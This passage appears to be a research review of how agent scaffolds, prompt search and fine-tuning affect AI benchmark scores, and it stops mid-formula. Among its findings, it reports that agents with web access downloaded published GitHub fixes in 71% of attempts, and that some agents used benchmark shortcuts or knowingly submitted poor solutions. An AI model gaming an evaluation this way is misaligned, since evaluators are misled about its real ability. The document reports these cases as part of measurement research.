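CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper. The agent has to install the necessary software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. Opus 4.5 solved 19 of the 45 tasks (42%) with CORE-Agent, the testers' standard scaffold, and 35 (78%) with Anthropic's Claude Code. The scaffold was the only intended change. Both figures come from single runs, but a difference of 16 tasks is too large to attribute to luck. The better run also cost less, $87 compared with $169 on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, so higher spending doesn't explain the gain.

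The later rise to 95%, or 42 of 44 tasks, came from regrading eight tasks and removing another. Attributing that rise to the scaffold would overstate the 36-point gain by almost half.

Claude Code did not help every model, even though Anthropic made all four of those in the table.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +8 |
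| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −4 |

With one run per entry, a difference of four tasks could easily be chance. Still, a comparison using only Opus 4.1 would have given no reason to switch scaffolds. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests two explanations for the jump. Anthropic may have trained its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

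### The CORE-Bench follow-up

In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues published a closer study of the benchmark. They read the agents' logs with the help of a language model and found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong answers in the key or impossible requirements. In 20 tasks, including four of those 15, an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper's results. One task was to give the label of the blue line in a graph, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default colour order. In total, 31 of the 45 tasks had a problem. The errors tended to lower scores and the shortcuts raised them, so even the corrected 95% is an uncertain measure of how well Opus 4.5 reproduces research.

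Nadgir and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks, added ten new ones, and then ran three models in several scaffolds on the resulting 39 tasks. Each figure below comes from one run.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% (Codex) | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% |

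A scaffold that suits one model can be a poor choice for another of similar strength. GPT-5.4 solved 17 more tasks in Codex than in CORE-Agent, with the same reasoning setting in both. (Its run in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, used a higher setting.) But Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so the old instructions probably don't hold back strong models in general, and new Claude models probably don't all work best in Claude Code.

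Opus 4.5's advantage in Claude Code was 36 points on the original benchmark but only about 8 points, or three tasks, here. The tasks, the grading and some settings all changed, so it is impossible to say how much of the original gap came from flaws in the benchmark. The time limits also differed, with CORE-Agent allowed five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes. In one case, Opus 4.6 calculated the right answer in Claude Code but ran out of time before submitting it.

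The failures themselves differed between scaffolds. Nadgir and colleagues had a language model sort all 56 by cause, with the following results:

| Cause | Claude Code (2 runs) | Codex (2 runs) | OpenCode (3 runs) | CORE-Agent (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Out of time after repeated failed repairs | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
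| Could not install required software | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Resorted to reading a figure or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Out of time because a program was slow | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong answer format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 |

Agents using OpenCode mostly failed to get the paper's code running. Agents using CORE-Agent usually produced a wrong answer, and they often read numbers off a graph instead of calculating them. GPT-5.4 did this in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex runs. Reading numbers off a graph succeeded 93% of the time when the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code.

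An overall score can hide such differences. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, yet the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of its three scaffolds, as did GPT-5.4. Each model was run only once per scaffold, so some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs.

Updating a scaffold can also make it worse. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 in two versions of Codex, and its accuracy was about 40% higher in the older one. In the newer version, the agent ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text.

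### Scaffolds that an AI improves

Engineers usually improve a scaffold by reading the logs of failed runs, guessing what went wrong and changing the code. Lee and colleagues built Meta-Harness, a system that gives this job to an AI. A folder holds the code, scores and full logs of every scaffold the system has tried. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, looks through the folder and writes new scaffolds. The system tests them on a set of tasks, adds the results to the folder and repeats the process. A typical run tries about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. The weights of the model inside the scaffold never change.

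The agent wrote much better scaffolds when it could read the detailed logs. In the classification experiment, its median scaffold with the logs reached 50.0% accuracy on the tasks used for the search. When the agent could see only the code and scores of earlier scaffolds, the median was 34.6%, and adding written summaries of the runs barely helped.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search produced a scaffold with which Opus 4.6 completed 76.4% of tasks. Nine scaffolds built by people ranged from 58.0% to 81.8% with the same model. But the search started from two good public scaffolds, and the better one already scored 74.7%, so the AI added 1.7 percentage points. With the weaker model Haiku 4.5, it added 3.9 points. Lee and colleagues also used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final test. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but a scaffold can fit a benchmark in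 less obvious ways.

The mathematics experiment is a better test because it used separate problems to design the scaffold and to test it. The AI used 250 problems to design a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems in a large collection. On 200 new problems, with three tries at each, the scaffold raised the average accuracy of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%. Four of those models had played no part in the design. However, an ordinary keyword search of the same collection reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from having the collection.

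Other teams have since developed the idea. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the model that does the tasks also improves its scaffold. It receives groups of similar failures and proposes small edits, and the system keeps only those that pass its tests. *HarnessFlow* (2026) reports an average gain of 10.89 percentage points over a plain scaffold on six benchmarks, and 3.95 points over Meta-Harness. HarnessFlow's search needs an automatic grader to score each candidate, so it suits programming better than work whose quality is hard to measure.

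Kim and colleagues studied whether such gains make rare successes more frequent or bring new tasks within reach. They used Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 writing the scaffolds, and ran the old and new ones many times on the same tasks. In LawBench, a model reads a description of a legal case and predicts the criminal charges. The small model GPT-OSS-20B tried each of 100 cases 64 times with each scaffold, and its average success rate per attempt was 25.14 percentage points higher with the new one.

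Most of that rise came from cases the model could already solve occasionally. It had solved 53 cases at least once with the old scaffold, and it solved 49 of these again with the new one. Those 49 accounted for 21.02 of the 25.14 points, an average rise of about 43 points per case. With the new scaffold, the model also had seven successes on cases it had never solved before, but it failed every attempt at the other four of the original 53. This is unusually direct evidence that a scaffold can make a model succeed much more often on the same tasks, although an average rise of 43 points does not mean that every case became reliable.

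The new scaffold helped more than a larger model when each case was attempted once, but not when it was attempted many times. With one attempt, GPT-OSS-20B in the new scaffold beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in the old one by 16.05 points. With eleven or more attempts, the larger model solved more of the cases at least once.

Hard tasks benefited less. On the hardest HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B solved 70.73% at least once in 128 tries with the old scaffold, and between 70.73% and 73.17% with the two new ones. The larger Qwen3-32B reached 78.05% with the old scaffold. When Kim and colleagues reran the search with more hard questions, single-attempt success rose by about 2 points, but the share of hard questions solved within 128 tries did not rise. New scaffolds helped more on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, raising the share of hard tasks solved at least once from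 82.54% to as much as 92.06%.

### Overfitting to a benchmark

A scaffold that people or an AI have repeatedly adjusted against the same tasks may work well only on those tasks. Kim and colleagues found an example in the code of their improved classification scaffold, which chose a prompt based on the number and length of the possible labels. One of the prompts allowed several labels per answer. This suited LawBench, where a case can involve several charges. But the scaffold also chose that prompt for Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, each with exactly one correct label. The model sometimes gave two labels and was marked wrong.

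On Banking77 and two other new datasets, the improved scaffold solved 6 to 11 percentage points fewer tasks within 64 tries than the simple one it had replaced. A scaffold from Lee and colleagues transferred better, averaging 73.1% on nine unfamiliar datasets, against 70.2% for the best alternative. But on Banking77 it too scored lower than a simpler method, with 82.7% against 86.0% for a simple prompt with 32 examples.

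Even when a gain is real, using the same amount of computing in a simpler way may have raised the score as much. An automatic search for a better scaffold runs the benchmark dozens of times and uses the grader's verdicts, while the old scaffold often gets only one attempt per task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared automatic scaffold improvement with simple ways of using more computing on each task, giving both similar budgets and feedback on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Automatic improvement did no better, and the improved scaffolds gave limited benefit on tasks outside the search.

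The standard protection against overfitting is to hold some tasks out. *HarnessCompass* (2026) searches for a scaffold using only 50 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, then tests the finished scaffold on the other 450. This shows whether the scaffold has overfitted to individual bugs, but not whether it has overfitted to the benchmark's general style, because the 450 come from the same source and use the same kind of grader.

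Nadgir and colleagues assembled a stricter test for CORE-Bench, with 19 tasks mostly from physics and engineering, which the original benchmark did not cover. Twelve configurations of Codex solved 84% to 100% of these tasks, compared with 85% to 97% on the repaired benchmark. Codex's high scores therefore do not seem to depend on the original fields, although with only 19 tasks, one failure changes the score by about 5 percentage points.

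## When a better scaffold adds little

Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard rose 36 percentage points when testers replaced their standard scaffold with Claude Code. METR later switched the same model to Claude Code on different tasks and found no measurable gain. The gains from scaffolds vary just as widely across other studies.

### METR's work on GPT-4

METR's experiment with GPT-4, published in March 2024, was an early sign that scaffold work could bring small returns. OpenAI's training raised the model's success rate from 5% to 30%, while METR's scaffold work raised it only from 30% to 38%. The gain from training was about as large as the gain METR's best agent made when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo.

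The 195 tasks came from 12 families, including repairing faulty servers, building simple websites and making rough numerical estimates. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and success rates had levelled off by that point, so a shortage of tokens doesn't explain the small gain. The effort wasn't trivial either, since METR trained the model that chose among proposed actions on 8,947 human ratings.

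Each success rate had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the 8-point gain was not statistically significant. The true gain could have been zero or roughly twice as large.

METR gave reasons why its estimates could be too high. It chose tasks that these agents could sometimes complete, and it kept some task families only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. This selection exaggerates the differences between agents. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% may be too low, which would make OpenAI's training look more effective than it was.

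The estimates could also have been too low. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and it left several obvious techniques untried, such as training the model on human demonstrations. The tasks may also have been close to work that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to do. Dangerous tasks might be further from that training and leave more room for easy improvements. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, it does not seem easy for others to make it dramatically more capable.

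### Claude Code and Codex on METR's tasks

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into Claude Code and Codex than METR had put into its scaffolds, so METR's critics suspected that its tests understated what the models could do. In February 2026, METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a plain ReAct agent, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's more elaborate scaffold. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times to propose actions, and several more times to rate the proposals. It then takes the highest-rated action.

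METR expresses results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. To check whether a difference between two horizons could be due to chance, METR used bootstrap samples. For each sample, a computer draws at random from the real results and puts each one back after drawing it, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates both horizons and notes which scaffold is ahead. If the order keeps changing between samples, it depends on which tasks happened to be in the test.

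Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not a significant difference. By the usual standard, one side would have to win about 97.5% of the samples.

When METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million per task, the time horizon barely changed. Results had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, which had left open the possibility that the commercial scaffolds needed more tokens.

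Some of the failures suggest that the commercial scaffolds were better suited to interactive work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do more. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited how many times the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 used up most of its queries in a script that did not print the answers. People normally use both products interactively and can correct such mistakes, but METR's agents worked alone.

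METR's comparison has weaknesses that favour its own scaffolds. For each model, METR used whichever of its two scaffolds had seemed better in preliminary tests, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. The software connecting Claude Code and Codex to the tests was unpolished, and METR thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might moderately improve their performance. METR also did not use the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex. It doubted that this version would have more than doubled the time horizon, but a much smaller increase would still matter.

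### Three scaffolds on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found much larger effects in a controlled comparison. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web research, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace published the study plan in advance and tested five models in three scaffolds. One scaffold was a standard ReAct agent. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without using any tools, then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

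The table shows the share of correct answers on 86 harder questions (GAIA's Level 2), with three attempts at each. The last two columns give the difference in percentage points between a model's best and worst scaffold, first for all attempts and then excluding those ended by a particular software error.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute | Gap | Gap without the error |
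|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the Claude models on 53 easier questions, where the gap without the error was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold for them on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap of the five models. But GPT-5.5, the best of the five in the plain ReAct agent, had the smallest. These results refute the idea that scaffold effects must shrink as models improve, but they don't show that the effects generally grow.

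The 28-point figure depends on how one counts attempts lost to a software error. During the tests, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's software library could not read. This ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two scaffolds with a planner. Opus lost 43 attempts this way in its best scaffold on the harder questions. The gap is 14 points if all 43 would have failed and 31 if all would have succeeded. Leaving them out gives 28, which assumes that the lost attempts were no harder than the rest.

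The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct agent used a web browser, while the other two shared the same search tool and text editor. Opus's scores on those two differed by only about 1 point, leaving out the lost attempts, so almost all of its 28-point gap is between the ReAct agent and the other two. That gap may come from the tools, the planning or both. Comparing the two scaffolds that shared tools gives clearer evidence for other models. Haiku did 26 points worse when it had to write its whole plan in advance, while Gemini did 11 points better.

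Starace had also planned to let the models reason at length before answering but switched this off because the costs were unpredictable. That may have exaggerated how much the scaffolds matter in normal use, because a written plan can partly replace a model's own reasoning. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found a hint of this in programming. When they switched off reasoning in a small Qwen model, its success rate fell by 11 percentage points in the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. They used only 45 tasks, so these differences could be due to chance.

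### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes the accuracy and cost of models on several agent benchmarks, often in more than one scaffold. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used HAL results for 18 models to test whether the model or the scaffold matters more. The benchmark and the cost of the run alone accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding which scaffold was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used.

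The effect of a scaffold often depended on the model. On GAIA, switching from HAL's general-purpose scaffold to Open Deep Research helped some models and hurt others. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order, so a leaderboard using one scaffold is a poor guide to the ranking under the other. On ScienceAgentBench, by contrast, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own programs consistently made models cheaper and more accurate.

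Controlling for cost probably understates the importance of models. Stronger models tend to be more expensive, so the cost of a run captures some of the difference between them. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate their effects from the benchmark's. And nearly every comparison starts from the same general-purpose scaffold, in which the model must write Python code for every action. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a different starting point would change the results.

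A more uniform test found the opposite, that the model mattered more than the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on the same 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds 0.3%. These percentages describe single attempts, while the HAL figures describe average scores, so their sizes can't be compared.

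Even here, the figure is small partly because the benchmark had become easy. Kimi K3 scored 96.0% in its worst scaffold and 97.7% in its best. That is only 1.7 points, but the better scaffold eliminated about 40% of the model's failures. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6% depending on the scaffold.

### How good the first scaffold was

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the quality of their baseline scaffolds. METR's ReAct and Triframe were already competent agents, with no obvious faults for Claude Code and Codex to correct. By contrast, CORE-Agent, the baseline in the CORE-Bench comparison, led some models to guess at results instead of repairing broken programs.

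A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can do even more damage. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. If the minimal adapter had been the baseline, the 54-point gain would have looked like the result of a better scaffold, when it came from making the existing one work properly. Such a fix does help anyone who was using the broken version, but it can't be repeated for further gains.

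When Liu and Han compared finished products, the differences were much smaller. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Four of the models attempted 445 tasks, and their scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points, even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool and about 800 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions, while Claude Code sends 16,600.

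The only large loss on this set was with Qwen3.8-27B, where OpenCode solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks than the other scaffolds. A plausible cause is that the model sometimes exceeded the response length limit. Claude Code then asked it to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit let the model solve some of the affected tasks, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

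Newer versions of a scaffold are not always better. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold with the same model. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens without a matching gain in quality.

### What kind of task it was

Scaffolds may matter more when a task doesn't follow a familiar pattern. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode, using ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. On bug repairs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. The strongest DeepSeek model scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

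In ProgramBench, an agent has to recreate a whole program, using an existing copy to find out how it behaves. Here it was the weaker models that gained little from OpenCode. On the full benchmark, OpenCode raised the strongest Qwen model's score from 42.88% to 51.68% and the strongest DeepSeek model's from 45.14% to 52.48%.

Hu and colleagues also built their own scaffold by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent. One task was to recreate jq, a tool for processing data. The Qwen model's copy passed 25% of the tests in mini-SWE-agent, where the model ran the original program 133 times with little purpose, and 68% in the new scaffold, where it ran the original 43 times. The useful additions included file tools and specialised helpers for studying the program and comparing its behaviour with the copy. Shortening the agent's history saved tokens but lowered both models' scores by 4 to 5 points, presumably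 because it removed details the agent needed later.

Long games may be another exception. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* found that improving the scaffold automatically brought no advantage on command-line tasks. But on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, rewriting the scaffold separately for each game beat repeated refinement in a fixed scaffold by 80% on the same budget. The paper attributes this to the games' unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback, which give the AI more to learn from than a single pass or fail.

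The type of task does not fully explain why a better scaffold sometimes adds little. METR's tasks ranged well beyond bug repairs, yet Claude Code and Codex brought no clear gain. The trend that Hu and colleagues found on SWE-bench Pro is uncertain because they used a sample of 300 tasks. The fall from 6 points to 2.67 amounts to 10 tasks, which could easily be chance.

### Whether the difference was real

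Liu and Han repeated identical runs to measure how much scores vary on their own. On the 45 hardest tasks, a repeat typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Most of the changes cancelled out, since some tasks went from failure to success and others from success to failure.

A statistically significant difference between scaffolds can disappear when another run is included. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which would have been significant on a standard test. Over both runs combined, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant. Liu and Han calculate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. With 45 tasks,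 even a 13-point difference would go undetected about half the time.

Chance therefore accounts for many reported differences of a few points, but not for the largest ones. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, and OpenCode solved 27 of them in both runs. The 36-point gain on CORE-Bench and the larger gaps on GAIA are also too big to dismiss as noise.

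Another hazard is that agents can look up the answers. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts. The researchers threw out those runs and blocked the network. Without such a block, a scaffold with better web tools may score higher because it makes cheating easier.

### Models trained for one scaffold

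A developer can train a model inside a particular scaffold, so that the model learns the scaffold's tools and formats along with the task. Such a model may do poorly in other scaffolds, and a scaffold may look excellent only because the model was trained in it.

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified with small open models that other teams had fine-tuned on coding work. The table compares two of these fine-tuned models with the models they came from. The teams that fine-tuned these two had collected their training examples in OpenHands.

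| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before fine-tuning | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| After fine-tuning by Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| After fine-tuning by SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

Nebius's training added 24.5 percentage points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. The SWE-Lego model's performance collapsed in OpenCode because the model wrote its tool requests in a format that OpenCode could not read. Thangarajah and colleagues think the deeper problem is planning, since models learn when to explore, act and try again in a particular scaffold. The results do not fit this explanation perfectly, because the SWE-Lego model gained even more in mini-SWE-agent, which has no planning phase, than in OpenHands.

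Other training experiments found similar losses. In *Orchard* (2026), models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of tasks in the scaffold used for their training and 19.0% to 28.0% in a different one. The kind of training may also matter. *CoTrace* (2026) reports that training on worked examples lowered a model's score in mini-SWE-agent from 34.7% to 24.7%, and that further training by trial and error raised it to 36.7%.

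A scaffold's benefit can also depend on which model it was built for. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), an AI adapted scaffolds for security work to individual models. A scaffold it built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 percentage points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. Gemma gained more, 32.2 points, from a scaffold built for it.

Training a model across many scaffolds might keep it from depending on one. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that had come to rely on one format for tool requests, one arrangement of the history, or a scaffold that told them when to reflect and stop. The developers responded by varying the scaffold during training.

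It is less clear how far this applies to the largest commercial models. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic improves Claude and Claude Code together, giving the pair an advantage that outsiders cannot easily copy, but they say they cannot show this with their data. Liu and Han's results count against a large advantage on programming tasks. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. METR's result for Opus 4.5 also counts against a large advantage. Anthropic may train its models in Claude Code without making them depend on it.

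### Improving the scaffold or waiting for the next model

If scaffold work often brings so little, a team might do better to wait for a stronger model. The best evidence for this is how fast scores have risen with new models in an unchanged scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scored 76.8%. A team that kept this simple scaffold and switched models would have gained 24 points with almost no work. The best public scaffold in Hu and colleagues' comparison raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 points.

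Broader comparisons also suggest that the model matters more than the scaffold. Liu and Han cite results from the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, where scores differed by 4.9 points among five scaffolds with the same model, but by 16.8 among twelve models in the same scaffold. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, too, OpenAI's training improved performance about three times as much as METR's engineering did.

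A better scaffold can improve an agent more than a new generation of models does. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, a new model in a simple agent usually failed to match the previous generation's best agent, although the gap had narrowed by late 2025. A team could also combine the two by putting the new model into the better scaffold.

A specialised scaffold can also save money. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the most extreme cases, one reached the same accuracy as the general scaffold for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so this saving is equivalent to two years of progress. Savings this large are not typical, though. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another.

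People who disagree about whether to improve a scaffold or wait for the next model often have different improvements in mind. Giving an agent a missing tool or fixing a serious fault can help more than a new model, and it may take only days. Refining a scaffold that already works well has usually added a few points at most on programming benchmarks, and there waiting for the next model has been the better choice. The evidence is less clear for open-ended work. On ProgramBench, the strongest models scored 7 to 9 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent, so a team with such tasks would have good reason to improve its scaffold now.

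None of these studies compared the labour involved. A fair test would give one team a fixed number of weeks to improve an old model's scaffold, then compare the result with a new model in the original scaffold. It would also need new tasks, to rule out overfitting.

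## Better prompts and light fine-tuning

People can improve a model without waiting for the next one. Besides building a better scaffold, they can rewrite the model's instructions, which costs very little, or fine-tune it on a small amount of data.

### Worked examples and instructions

A simple way to adapt a language model to a task is to put a few solved examples in the prompt. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested this on four small base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. Across seven benchmarks, the models averaged 7.5% in the standard set-up, which mostly used no examples, and 18.1% with examples.

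Part of this gain came from removing the chat template that the standard set-up placed around each question. Base models handle this conversation format badly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both set-ups included worked examples, but the average score rose from 20.4% to 45.0% without the template. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can write correct tool requests, the examples barely helped, and the score stayed below 2%.

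Newer models follow written instructions well, so a prompt can describe a good method instead of demonstrating it. The simplest such instruction is to reason step by step before answering. Longer ones list the steps and the common mistakes to avoid, and specify the form of the answer.

Small changes in wording can also make a model much less accurate. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) used a program to search for additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME, an American mathematics competition. Adding a few irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, cut its accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its responses with the placeholder "<final answer>", copied from the formatting instructions, instead of a number. The search was designed to find the worst case, so ordinary prompts will seldom be this harmful, but a tester who used such a prompt would badly underestimate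 the model.

### Automatic search for a better prompt

GEPA is designed mainly to improve prompts. It runs the current prompt on a few training tasks and collects the full text of the attempts and any grader feedback, such as compiler error messages. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. It then picks the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one task. Always revising the prompt with the best average score worked less well, because the search got stuck on one strategy.

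One of the prompts GEPA improved was for the second search in HotpotQA. The original prompt only asked for a query. GEPA's version told the model to look for what the first search had missed and not to rephrase the question. Rephrasing the question kept Qwen3-8B from finding the article on George Litto in Kim and colleagues' experiment. With GEPA's prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score on HotpotQA rose from 38% to 69%.

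Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. The table shows Qwen3 8B's scores. GRPO used 24,000 attempts for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing two searches) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
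| HoVer (checking factual claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA's largest gains came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where a prompt can explain what to search for. GRPO scored higher on AIME, perhaps because hard mathematics depends less on knowing the rules of the task, but the AIME test had only 30 problems, which is too few to be sure.

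The comparison favours GEPA in two ways. GEPA used comments on each attempt, while GRPO used only a score. Also, 24,000 attempts is few for reinforcement learning, which often uses hundreds of thousands. The results show that searching for a prompt can outperform reinforcement learning when attempts are limited, but not that it would with many more.

Prompts can also work on models other than the one they were developed for. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 points for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

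### How fine-tuning works

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on good attempts at a task. Training adjusts the weights so that each token in those attempts becomes more probable, given the text before it. The attempts can come from people, from a stronger model (distillation), or from the model's own successes. To save computing, many teams use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

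In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts during training, and a verifier scores them. For tasks with a checkable answer, the score, or reward, is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and compares each reward r_i with the others in the group:

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

The result, A_i, is called the advantage. Training makes an attempt's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

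Take the agent that fixes a bug only when it first reproduces the fault, which it does in one run out of 20. Suppose that reproducing the fault always leads to success. In a typical group of 20 attempts, one succeeds, so the average reward is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The successful attempt has an advantage of 4.36, and each failed one has −0.23. The success makes the steps that all the attempts share, such as opening the file, more probable, while the failures make them less probable, and these effects roughly cancel out. Reproducing the fault occurs only in the success, so it becomes more probable. The next group will then tend to contain more successes, which raise that probability further.

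A simple model shows how the success rate p changes. If the choice of approach depends on a single number, the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), the average GRPO update increases that number by

η√(p(1 − p)),

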